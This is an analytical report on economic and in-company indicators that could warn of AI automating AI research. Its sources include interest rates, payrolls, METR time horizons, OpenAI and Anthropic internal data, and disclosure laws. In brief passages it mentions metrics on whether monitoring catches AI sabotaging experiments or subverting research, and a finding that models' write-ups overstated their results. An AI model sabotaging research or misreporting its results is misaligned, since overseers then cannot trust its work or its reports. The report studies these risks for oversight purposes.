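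The lab chose this method so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. That is defensible, since automation could keep capital's share rising when it would otherwise have levelled off. But a strong grade then shows only that the share is well above its 2010 level, not that AI raised it. Nordhaus had already found the upward trend in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. He wrote that economists did not understand its causes well, and that some suspected housing or measurement errors.

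A clear break in the trend would be better evidence. If capital's share had been rising by half a percentage point a year and then rose by two points a year for several years, the old causes would be much less likely to explain the faster rise.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Most of the tracker's indicators show a transformation only once it is under way. The real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, could rise earlier. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that this rate should already be high if investors expect transformative AI soon.

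People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save. An extra thousand dollars matters less to someone with a high income, so they would rather spend the money now, or even borrow. Lenders must then receive a higher return to part with their money. A standard equation in economics expresses this:

*r = ρ + θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth people expect in their consumption, and *ρ* (rho) is the return they would require for waiting even if they expected to get no richer. The letter *θ* (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 2, a 1 percent rise in consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 2 percent less to them.

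Suppose *ρ* is 1 percent, and people who had expected growth of 2 percent a year come to expect 10 percent:

| | Real interest rate at 2% expected growth | Real interest rate at 10% expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* = 1 | 3% | 11% |
| *θ* = 2 | 5% | 21% |

Either rise would be very large. Fear of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. An extra 5 percent chance each year that everyone dies would have the same effect as raising *ρ* by about five percentage points. We therefore could not tell from a high rate whether investors were hopeful about AI or afraid of it.

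Interest rates on longer loans would give earlier warning. If investors expected growth to jump from 2 to 10 percent in fifteen years, the 30-year rate in the *θ* = 1 example would be 7 percent, the average of fifteen years at 3 percent and fifteen at 11. The ten-year rate would still be 3 percent. The Stanford lab tracks the ten-year rate, so its indicator would respond only when investors expected the jump within a decade.

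In early 2023, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating its likelihood. They take the first possibility seriously because large markets are often good at combining what many people know.

### Reasons to distrust the interest-rate signal

Investors may be wrong. Low interest rates in 2023 showed no sign that they expected a transformation before the 2050s, but the AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If that forecast is right and rapid growth follows, bond investors in 2023 failed to foresee a transformation that was only a few years away.

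Investors who do foresee the change may also be unable to profit from it. They could bet against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. If the rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2 to 3 percent, its price would fall by about a quarter. But the bet pays off early only if other investors come to agree. If the others notice only after growth has sped up dramatically, the investor collects the winnings when everyone is already much richer and money matters less. If AI kills everyone, the investor won't live to spend them. An investor who has to pay to keep the bet open for ten years may reasonably decide against it.

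Another problem is that interest rates depend on more than expected growth. When a government borrows heavily, it competes for savings and may have to offer lenders higher rates. AI itself also affects rates in other ways. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* explains that building data centres increases the demand for savings, but that weak housing investment has offset much of the effect.

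These other causes matter most when investors are only partly convinced. If investors saw a 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth and a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth, expected growth would be 2.8 percent. With *θ* at 1, the interest rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points, or by less if the uncertainty made people save more. Government borrowing could plausibly cause a rise of that size.

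Transformative AI might not raise interest rates at all. In the model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), richer households end up controlling more AI labour, and expectations of this raise rates considerably before the AI arrives. But a later paper by Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The two models differ in their assumptions about who gains from AI and who holds safe bonds.

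The best direct evidence also goes against the simple equation. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

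In a simple version of the standard model with *θ* at 2, the average fall would mean that investors expected consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly. It could also mean that they saw a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. It seems odd that news of faster AI progress would have either effect. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. For example, the gains from AI might go to wealthy households that save most of their income and buy safe bonds, or a richer economy might make the government's debt safer. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

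These results suggest that investors take AI seriously, because model releases seem to move the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI companies. The results also make small changes in interest rates very hard to interpret. A rise of several percentage points that government debt and inflation could not explain would still be an important warning, but the absence of such a rise is only weak evidence that transformative AI is not close.

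### Signals from markets, companies and payrolls

Several other kinds of data could also move before productivity does:

| Data | What they measure | How soon they appear | What else could move them | Expectation or change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | What investors will pay for future profits | At once | Interest rates, speculation | Expectation |
| Data-centre investment | Spending on buildings, chips and other equipment | Weeks after each quarter | Chip prices, cheap credit | Mostly expectation |
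| AI company revenue | What customers pay for AI | Weeks after each quarter at listed companies, irregularly at private ones | Price cuts, deals between suppliers and customers | Mostly change |
| Electricity generation | Power produced for all purposes | About two months after each month | Weather, electric cars, new factories | Change |
| Young workers' employment in exposed jobs | How many people aged 22 to 25 have jobs that AI could partly do | One or two months after each month | Interest rates, remote work | Both |

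Stock prices react fastest, but a single price combines several beliefs. A common formula for a share whose dividends grow steadily is:

*price = next year's dividend ÷ (return investors require − growth of dividends)*

A stock-market boom need not mean that investors expect faster growth, because share prices also rise when investors accept a lower return. A share that will pay a $4 dividend next year is worth $100 if investors require an 8 percent return and expect dividends to grow by 4 percent a year. It would be worth $133 if they came to expect 5 percent growth, but also if they still expected 4 percent growth and required a return of only 7 percent.

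The stock market as a whole might also hardly react to an approaching transformation. If faster expected growth raises interest rates, investors will require a higher return from shares as well. Raising both the growth rate and the required return by one percentage point leaves the price at $100. Shares in AI companies could still rise as investors moved money into them.

Investors can also misprice a technology even when they are right about its importance. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) uses the internet boom of the late 1990s as its main example. Many internet companies were worth far less than investors paid, although the internet became central to the economy. Wang and Chen think AI is a similar mixture, with solid profits at some chip makers and much more speculative prices elsewhere.

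### Investment, revenue and electricity

Building a data centre shows a stronger belief in AI than buying a share, because a company can sell a share the next day. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related investment will be about $765 billion in 2026 and about $1.6 trillion in 2031. That implies growth of 16 percent a year, which is fast for an industry but not explosive.

If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent annual return, $765 billion of investment has to bring in roughly $200 billion a year after running costs. If companies invested that much every year, they would eventually need about $1 trillion a year, or roughly 1 percent of world output. Investors could therefore justify today's spending by expecting AI to become a very large industry, without expecting it to transform the economy. But Andrews and Farboodi describe a more detailed model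 by Wachter and Wachter, in which the investment plans of large technology companies imply expectations of high GDP growth, with large uncertainty.

Revenue is better evidence of use because customers are paying for something they can have now. It can also move long before GDP, because while the industry is small, tripling its revenue would barely change world growth but would be obvious in the companies' accounts. Carollo and colleagues found in their Federal Reserve review that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and already accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

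What rising revenue indicates depends on which companies earn it. The chip maker Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $75.2 billion from data centres. Those sales are investment by Nvidia's customers, so they mostly reflect what the customers expect. Some money may also circulate within the industry, as when a supplier invests in an AI company that then buys the supplier's products.

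Revenue can also understate AI use. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. If companies passed the full saving on to customers, AI use could triple in a year without revenue rising.

Electricity data are harder to distort because a computer uses power whatever its owner expects. Wang and Chen report an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' consumption will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, about 14 percent a year. But national figures combine data centres with heating, air conditioning and all other uses. And if power companies cannot build fast enough, some of the extra demand will lead to higher prices or delayed projects rather than more generation.

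Computation can also increase without much more electricity. Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed for a given amount of computation had fallen roughly ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. Flat electricity use would be evidence against a boom in robots and factories, but weaker evidence against better software running on existing chips.

### Young workers

Employers can cut hiring long before they dismiss anyone. If a company normally replaces 10 percent of its staff each year and reduces hiring by a fifth, its workforce shrinks by only 2 percent in the first year. Young people notice first because they are looking for their first jobs.

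*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

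The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and there is no similar gap among experienced workers. It is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, which is what we would expect if AI were the cause. It would be hard to see in national employment figures because it affects so few workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the workers in the ADP sample, and about two thirds of all workers in the sample were in the more exposed occupations. If the same proportion of young workers were in those occupations, a 19 percent shortfall among them would amount to less than 1 percent of total employment.

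Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Part of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Other research is just as mixed. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Lambert and Schindler found that junior workers' share of hiring had fallen in jobs exposed to AI, but that exposure to remote work could explain the pattern. The gap in the ADP data remains after an adjustment for remote work. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total American employment, and a follow-up study by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn found none. Both results are compatible with the ADP gap, which is too small to show up in total employment.

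A Danish study that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises found an age pattern similar to the American one, but the pattern was the same whether or not firms encouraged their staff to use AI. That counts against the simplest explanation, that firms hire fewer young people because AI is already doing their work. Another American study, however, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI.

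Both results could be right if some employers act on expectations. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points out that firms may change their hiring plans before they use any AI. A manager who thinks a chatbot will soon do a junior analyst's work may leave the job unfilled this year. If the chatbot disappoints, the company will have to hire again, and the fall in youth employment will have been a false alarm. To tell whether a firm hired fewer juniors because AI was doing their work or because managers expected it to, researchers need to know how much the firm used AI and whether its output held up.

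The same comparison works for the economy as a whole. If stock prices and data-centre investment soar for years while revenue from ordinary customers stays flat, investors have probably expected too much. If revenue and AI use climb quickly while interest rates stay low, investors might instead be slow to recognise what is happening.

All these data would give less warning if a company kept its best models for its own research. The company would still need chips and electricity, but outsiders could not easily tell research from ordinary service to customers. Investors might react to a leak or a rumour, but they cannot react to a system that nobody outside the company has heard of. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields seemed to start moving before a model's release, perhaps because companies had already shown some models to outside experts.

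## Which data from inside AI development would give earlier warning?

If AI took over research inside one company, the first signs would appear in that company's computing bills, its code, how its researchers spent their working days, and the test scores of its unreleased models. This data could give earlier warning than any economic statistic, but only if someone outside the company could see it.

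AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which followed a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper also explains that the length of the warning would depend on how the AI learns. An AI that learns new subjects from little data and can practise in simulation might affect other industries almost as soon as it had automated AI research. If it needed a lot of data from each industry, or had to learn by slow trial and error, its effects on other industries would come later, and governments could use that time to respond.

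### GovAI's fourteen metrics

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, has drawn up a detailed list of what companies and outsiders could track. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics in four groups:

| Group | Source of the data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Controlled tests | Scores on research tasks; AI alone compared with people using AI; whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage experiments |
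| Survey-based | Questions to researchers | Reported productivity gains; AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run |
| Operational | Records of research as it happens | Researchers' use of time; defects in AI-written work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisational | Budgets, staffing and rules | Computing's share of research spending; number of researchers; what AI may do without approval |

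Computing's share of research spending, which Chan and colleagues call the capital share, is fairly easy to calculate. A company that uses AI in place of researchers should spend more on computing relative to pay. But the share can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers, making computing's share 83 percent. If it doubles its computing budget to train a bigger model, the share rises to 91 percent, even though no researcher's job has changed.

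Data on how the company uses its computing power would help explain the higher share. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift computing power towards internal inference, or running finished models for the company's own purposes. If the extra $10 billion paid for AI agents that write code and run experiments, automation would be a much better explanation.

Software could also record how researchers spend their time. An AI system would sort the activity on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI output. A shift from writing code to instructing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation, and it would come from real work instead of a test. The software would miss the thinking researchers do away from their desks, and researchers may not want their employer to watch their screens.

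The number of researchers a company employs is a poor early signal. AI can make each researcher more valuable as long as some of the work still requires people, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it needed no researchers. Toner and colleagues add that a company could sideline its researchers well before dismissing any of them.

Many of the metrics also concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. Chan and colleagues would worry if AI played a growing part in major decisions while more of its work was defective. That combination could be a warning of irreversible harm even if progress had not sped up.

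### Cotra's proposals

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wants to know how much companies let AI do without people. She suggested several measures in an interview that Mogensen and Stockton summarise in *Beyond benchmarks*.

Cotra would rather know what fraction of a company's pull requests AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed than how much of its code AI writes, the figure AI companies like to announce. A pull request is a proposal to merge new code into a project, and another programmer normally has to approve it. If AI writes 95 percent of the code but people check all of it, the company can merge code only as fast as they can review it. But if AI writes 70 percent of the pull requests and reviews half of those, 35 percent are merged with hardly any human work. A high fraction could also mean that the company has become careless, so it should be compared with the defect rate.

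Cotra also wants more controlled trials that randomly assign who may use AI or for which tasks. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. A newer METR trial suggests the opposite, but problems with its method limit confidence in the result. AI companies could run trials themselves by giving a new internal tool to randomly chosen teams first. The main drawback is that trials are slow. If a trial takes six months and models improve substantially every three, the published result describes tools that researchers have already replaced.

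Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Cotra suggests that they publish the highest score of any internal model on a fixed schedule, for example every three months. Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model in January, uses it for research and releases it in December. With the three-month schedule, outsiders would learn of its abilities within three months instead of after eleven.

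Data on companies' internal models seemed less urgent in 2025, when most researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought that the best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. They reasoned that a company that hid its best work would look weak to investors. Tom Davidson of Forethought warned that companies might start holding models back once AI did most of their research. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since held back stronger models, though mainly because of safety concerns.

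### Tests of what AI can do

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes. METR times people on more than a hundred software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimates how each agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

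The horizon has grown faster than expected. In January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and models were close to solving all the tasks it had.

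Such a wide interval makes the horizon hard to use for forecasting. Toner and colleagues think that a high degree of automation will probably require AI to do tasks that take people several months. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, the pace given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 12-hour horizon would then reach one working month, or 170 hours, in about 15 months. A 66-hour horizon would reach it in less than six months, and a 5.3-hour horizon in 20 months.

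Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. When Chan and colleagues wrote their paper, the best model reached 80 percent reliability only on tasks that took an expert about 70 minutes or less.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models' results differed between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, models kept improving exponentially on some of the tasks, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where success is quick and easy to check.

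Other tests give a more favourable picture of AI's research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended AI research tasks to test how well models choose experiments. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that it overtook the best experts only about four months earlier.

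In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, though their write-ups overstated what they had found.

These results are compatible, because choosing informative experiments for a given problem is different from inventing a new method. Both tests are also small. Epoch AI's test covers a single invention, which may have been unusually hard to find. TasteVal gave the coding to a separate agent, so it doesn't show whether a model could carry out a whole research project.

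Epoch AI's test also shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. To repeat the test fairly, Epoch AI would need another recent discovery that the latest models hadn't been exposed to.

### What agents do inside OpenAI

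OpenAI has twice published figures on its own research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put median spending at $2,400 a day. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Spending measures how much researchers use AI, but not what they gain from it.

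The success rate on real research tasks is more informative. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

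These tasks are more realistic than benchmark tasks because researchers needed them done. But researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they learned to hand over only suitable tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same, while a shift to harder tasks would make the rate understate the agents' improvement. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was unclear.

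The September report also shows how much people still contributed. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. Researchers were running a record number of experiments each, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than the year before.

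The number of requests for technical help is one of OpenAI's simplest measures, and it may be among the hardest to distort because, unlike a benchmark score, it was not something anyone had set out to improve. Researchers were posting fewer of these requests in one of the main internal channels, and a team that used to hold help sessions had stopped because so few people came. Colleagues said agents had become very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

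### From faster work to faster progress

Finishing tasks faster does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey gave a median estimate that AI tools made them three times as fast, but estimated that the tools raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap may arise because people use AI for analyses they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. METR sees tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

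The amount of code merged can overstate how much AI speeds up research, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Suppose, for illustration, that output is proportional to the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else a researcher does. If everything else stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by about 2.8. But if AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

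The most direct evidence on overall progress comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

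Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but is far from certain.

Public data alone would give a weaker signal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that newer internal models raised an estimate from one of Anthropic's earlier model reports from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

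Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. The capability of a model depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. On a logarithmic scale the two add up:

*progress = software progress + growth in training computation*

Suppose software and computation each used to supply half of all progress. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, software progress must triple for total progress to double, because software's contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. If software used to supply two thirds, it must progress 2.5 times as fast as before.

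Software progress also depends on experiments, which need computing power. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing for experiments matter about equally. If experiments can use no more computing than before, multiplying software progress by 2.5 requires about six times as much research work (2.5²). Cotra widens this to a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI. She then raises the estimate to about ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

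The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance:

| Weight of researchers' work, compared with computing for experiments | Research work needed for software progress 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3.7 times as much |
| 50% | 6 times as much |
| 30% | 21 times as much |

Pretraining loss, which does not depend on benchmarks, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first and longest stage of its training. OpenAI published its record of this loss in November, using its own code as the text. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between loss and computing power would suggest a slowdown instead.

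The change is large, but the figures don't show what caused it. More computing power, better data, human ideas and AI's help with research could all have contributed. A given fall in loss also doesn't bring a fixed gain in useful ability, so the factor of seven can't be compared with METR's factor of two at Anthropic.

A new kind of model can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four capability measures. The best fit was a jump when reasoning models appeared, after which they improved two to three times as fast as other models. Self-sustaining acceleration requires software efficiency to double more than once for each doubling of total research effort, and none of these measurements shows that this is happening now.

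### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Participants in the Georgetown workshop mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away evidence for the other. When an AI system struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one person blamed a lack of general intelligence, while another blamed poor software that developers would soon fix. When AI took over more tasks, one person expected it to take over the rest faster, while another thought developers had just automated the tasks easiest to describe and check.

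They describe four possible courses for automated research. Each can accommodate the rise in OpenAI's success rate from 23 to 46 percent, but some later observations would be harder for its supporters to explain:

| Expected course | How it explains OpenAI's figures | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion: each gain speeds up the next | Early growth that will compound | AI does nearly all research tasks, but progress gets no faster |
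| Fizzle: AI does more of the research, but returns diminish | Real gains that will bring less and less | Progress keeps accelerating without more computing power |
| Bottleneck: some tasks resist automation | AI is finishing the easier tasks | AI chooses research directions as well as people do |
| Expanding work: progress creates new tasks for people | Researchers are moving on to other work | Researchers find nothing useful left to do |

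METR's finding of doubled progress doesn't rule out a severe bottleneck, because research could go twice as fast even if half of the work still couldn't be automated. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup is harder to reconcile with one, since at most a tenth of the original work could remain unautomated. But that estimate relies on assumptions that a sceptic could reject.

The most informative evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. AI can automate research fully only once it can do the tasks at the top, and there may be little sign of that until shortly before it happens. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next. The evidence on the third rung, ideas, is mixed. That rung includes proposing experiments and drawing conclusions from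 them, and in TasteVal a model did both more efficiently than the experts. But Epoch AI's test and METR's judgement tasks suggest that AI still struggles to come up with good new methods.

### Who can see the data

Most information about automated AI research becomes public only when a company chooses to release it. A company can leave out weak results or describe strong ones cautiously. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

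The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If this is right, the public got the signal almost four months late, when METR published the review on 5 November. In the meantime, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market listing document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

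METR learned as much as it did because it had staff inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six METR employees have access similar to Anthropic's own staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies let evaluators publish their own conclusions, but both can remove confidential information, and OpenAI can ask for delays.

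Anthropic made such redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which of its findings depended on the missing material. But outsiders cannot check its reasoning, and METR itself thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

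State laws require some disclosure, mostly about safety procedures and incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require similar frameworks from January 2027, with incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit might uncover a badly supervised research system, but a company could automate its research without having any incident to report. Toner and colleagues noted in January that the early disclosure laws did not focus on such automation.

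Researchers disagree about whether companies should report to the public or in confidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Cotra thinks there are so few leading companies that people could guess which figures belonged to which company. A small government agency might also struggle to interpret the data, or to persuade others to act on evidence they could not see. OpenAI says companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

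Expert forecasts can draw attention to changes that no single measure captures. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters what they expect in six months, one year and five years. The questions cover benchmark scores and real events, such as whether companies will say that AI has slowed their hiring. Over time, the answers should show whose view of AI predicts best, but panellists who know only public information could miss a change inside a company.

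Narayanan and Kapoor plan to use their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, as a public warning system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they want it to identify when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They consider such capability necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient, because obstacles outside the AI could still delay the effect. Agents reaching that level would therefore be a good test of their theory, because if large effects followed quickly, those obstacles would have been weaker than they think.

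### How the indicators compare

The lead times in this table are rough judgements about when each indicator would change relative to wider economic effects, because no company has yet fully automated AI research. Even if an indicator changes early, the public can still learn of it late if the company takes months to publish it.

| Indicator | Likely lead time | Reliability | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
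| METR's time horizons | Long: ability comes before widespread use | Good for checkable tasks, poor once models solve most of them | Good for released models |
| Tests of research judgement and invention | Long | Moderate: few tasks, and answers can enter training data | Good for released models |
| Controlled trials of productivity | Medium | High for the tools tested, but results date quickly | Good if outsiders run them |
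| Research tasks completed unaided | Medium | Moderate: researchers choose the tasks and the company judges success | At the company's discretion |
| Code that AI both writes and reviews | Medium | Moderate: needs data on defects too | Little |
| Researchers' use of time | Medium | Moderate: misses effort and thinking off screen | At the company's discretion |
| Staff estimates of productivity gains | Medium | Low | Some published surveys |
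| Computing's share of research spending | Medium | Low unless combined with how the company uses its computing | Little, beyond outside estimates |
| Overall pace of capability progress | Short to medium: the acceleration has already begun | Moderate: the cause is hard to establish | Partial, with the best evidence often redacted |
| Gap between internal and public models | Short to medium | High if measured on the same tests | Very little |
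| Number of researchers | Short, or none | Low | Partial, from public profiles |
| Expert forecasting panels | Varies with the question | Still to be tested on large changes | Good |
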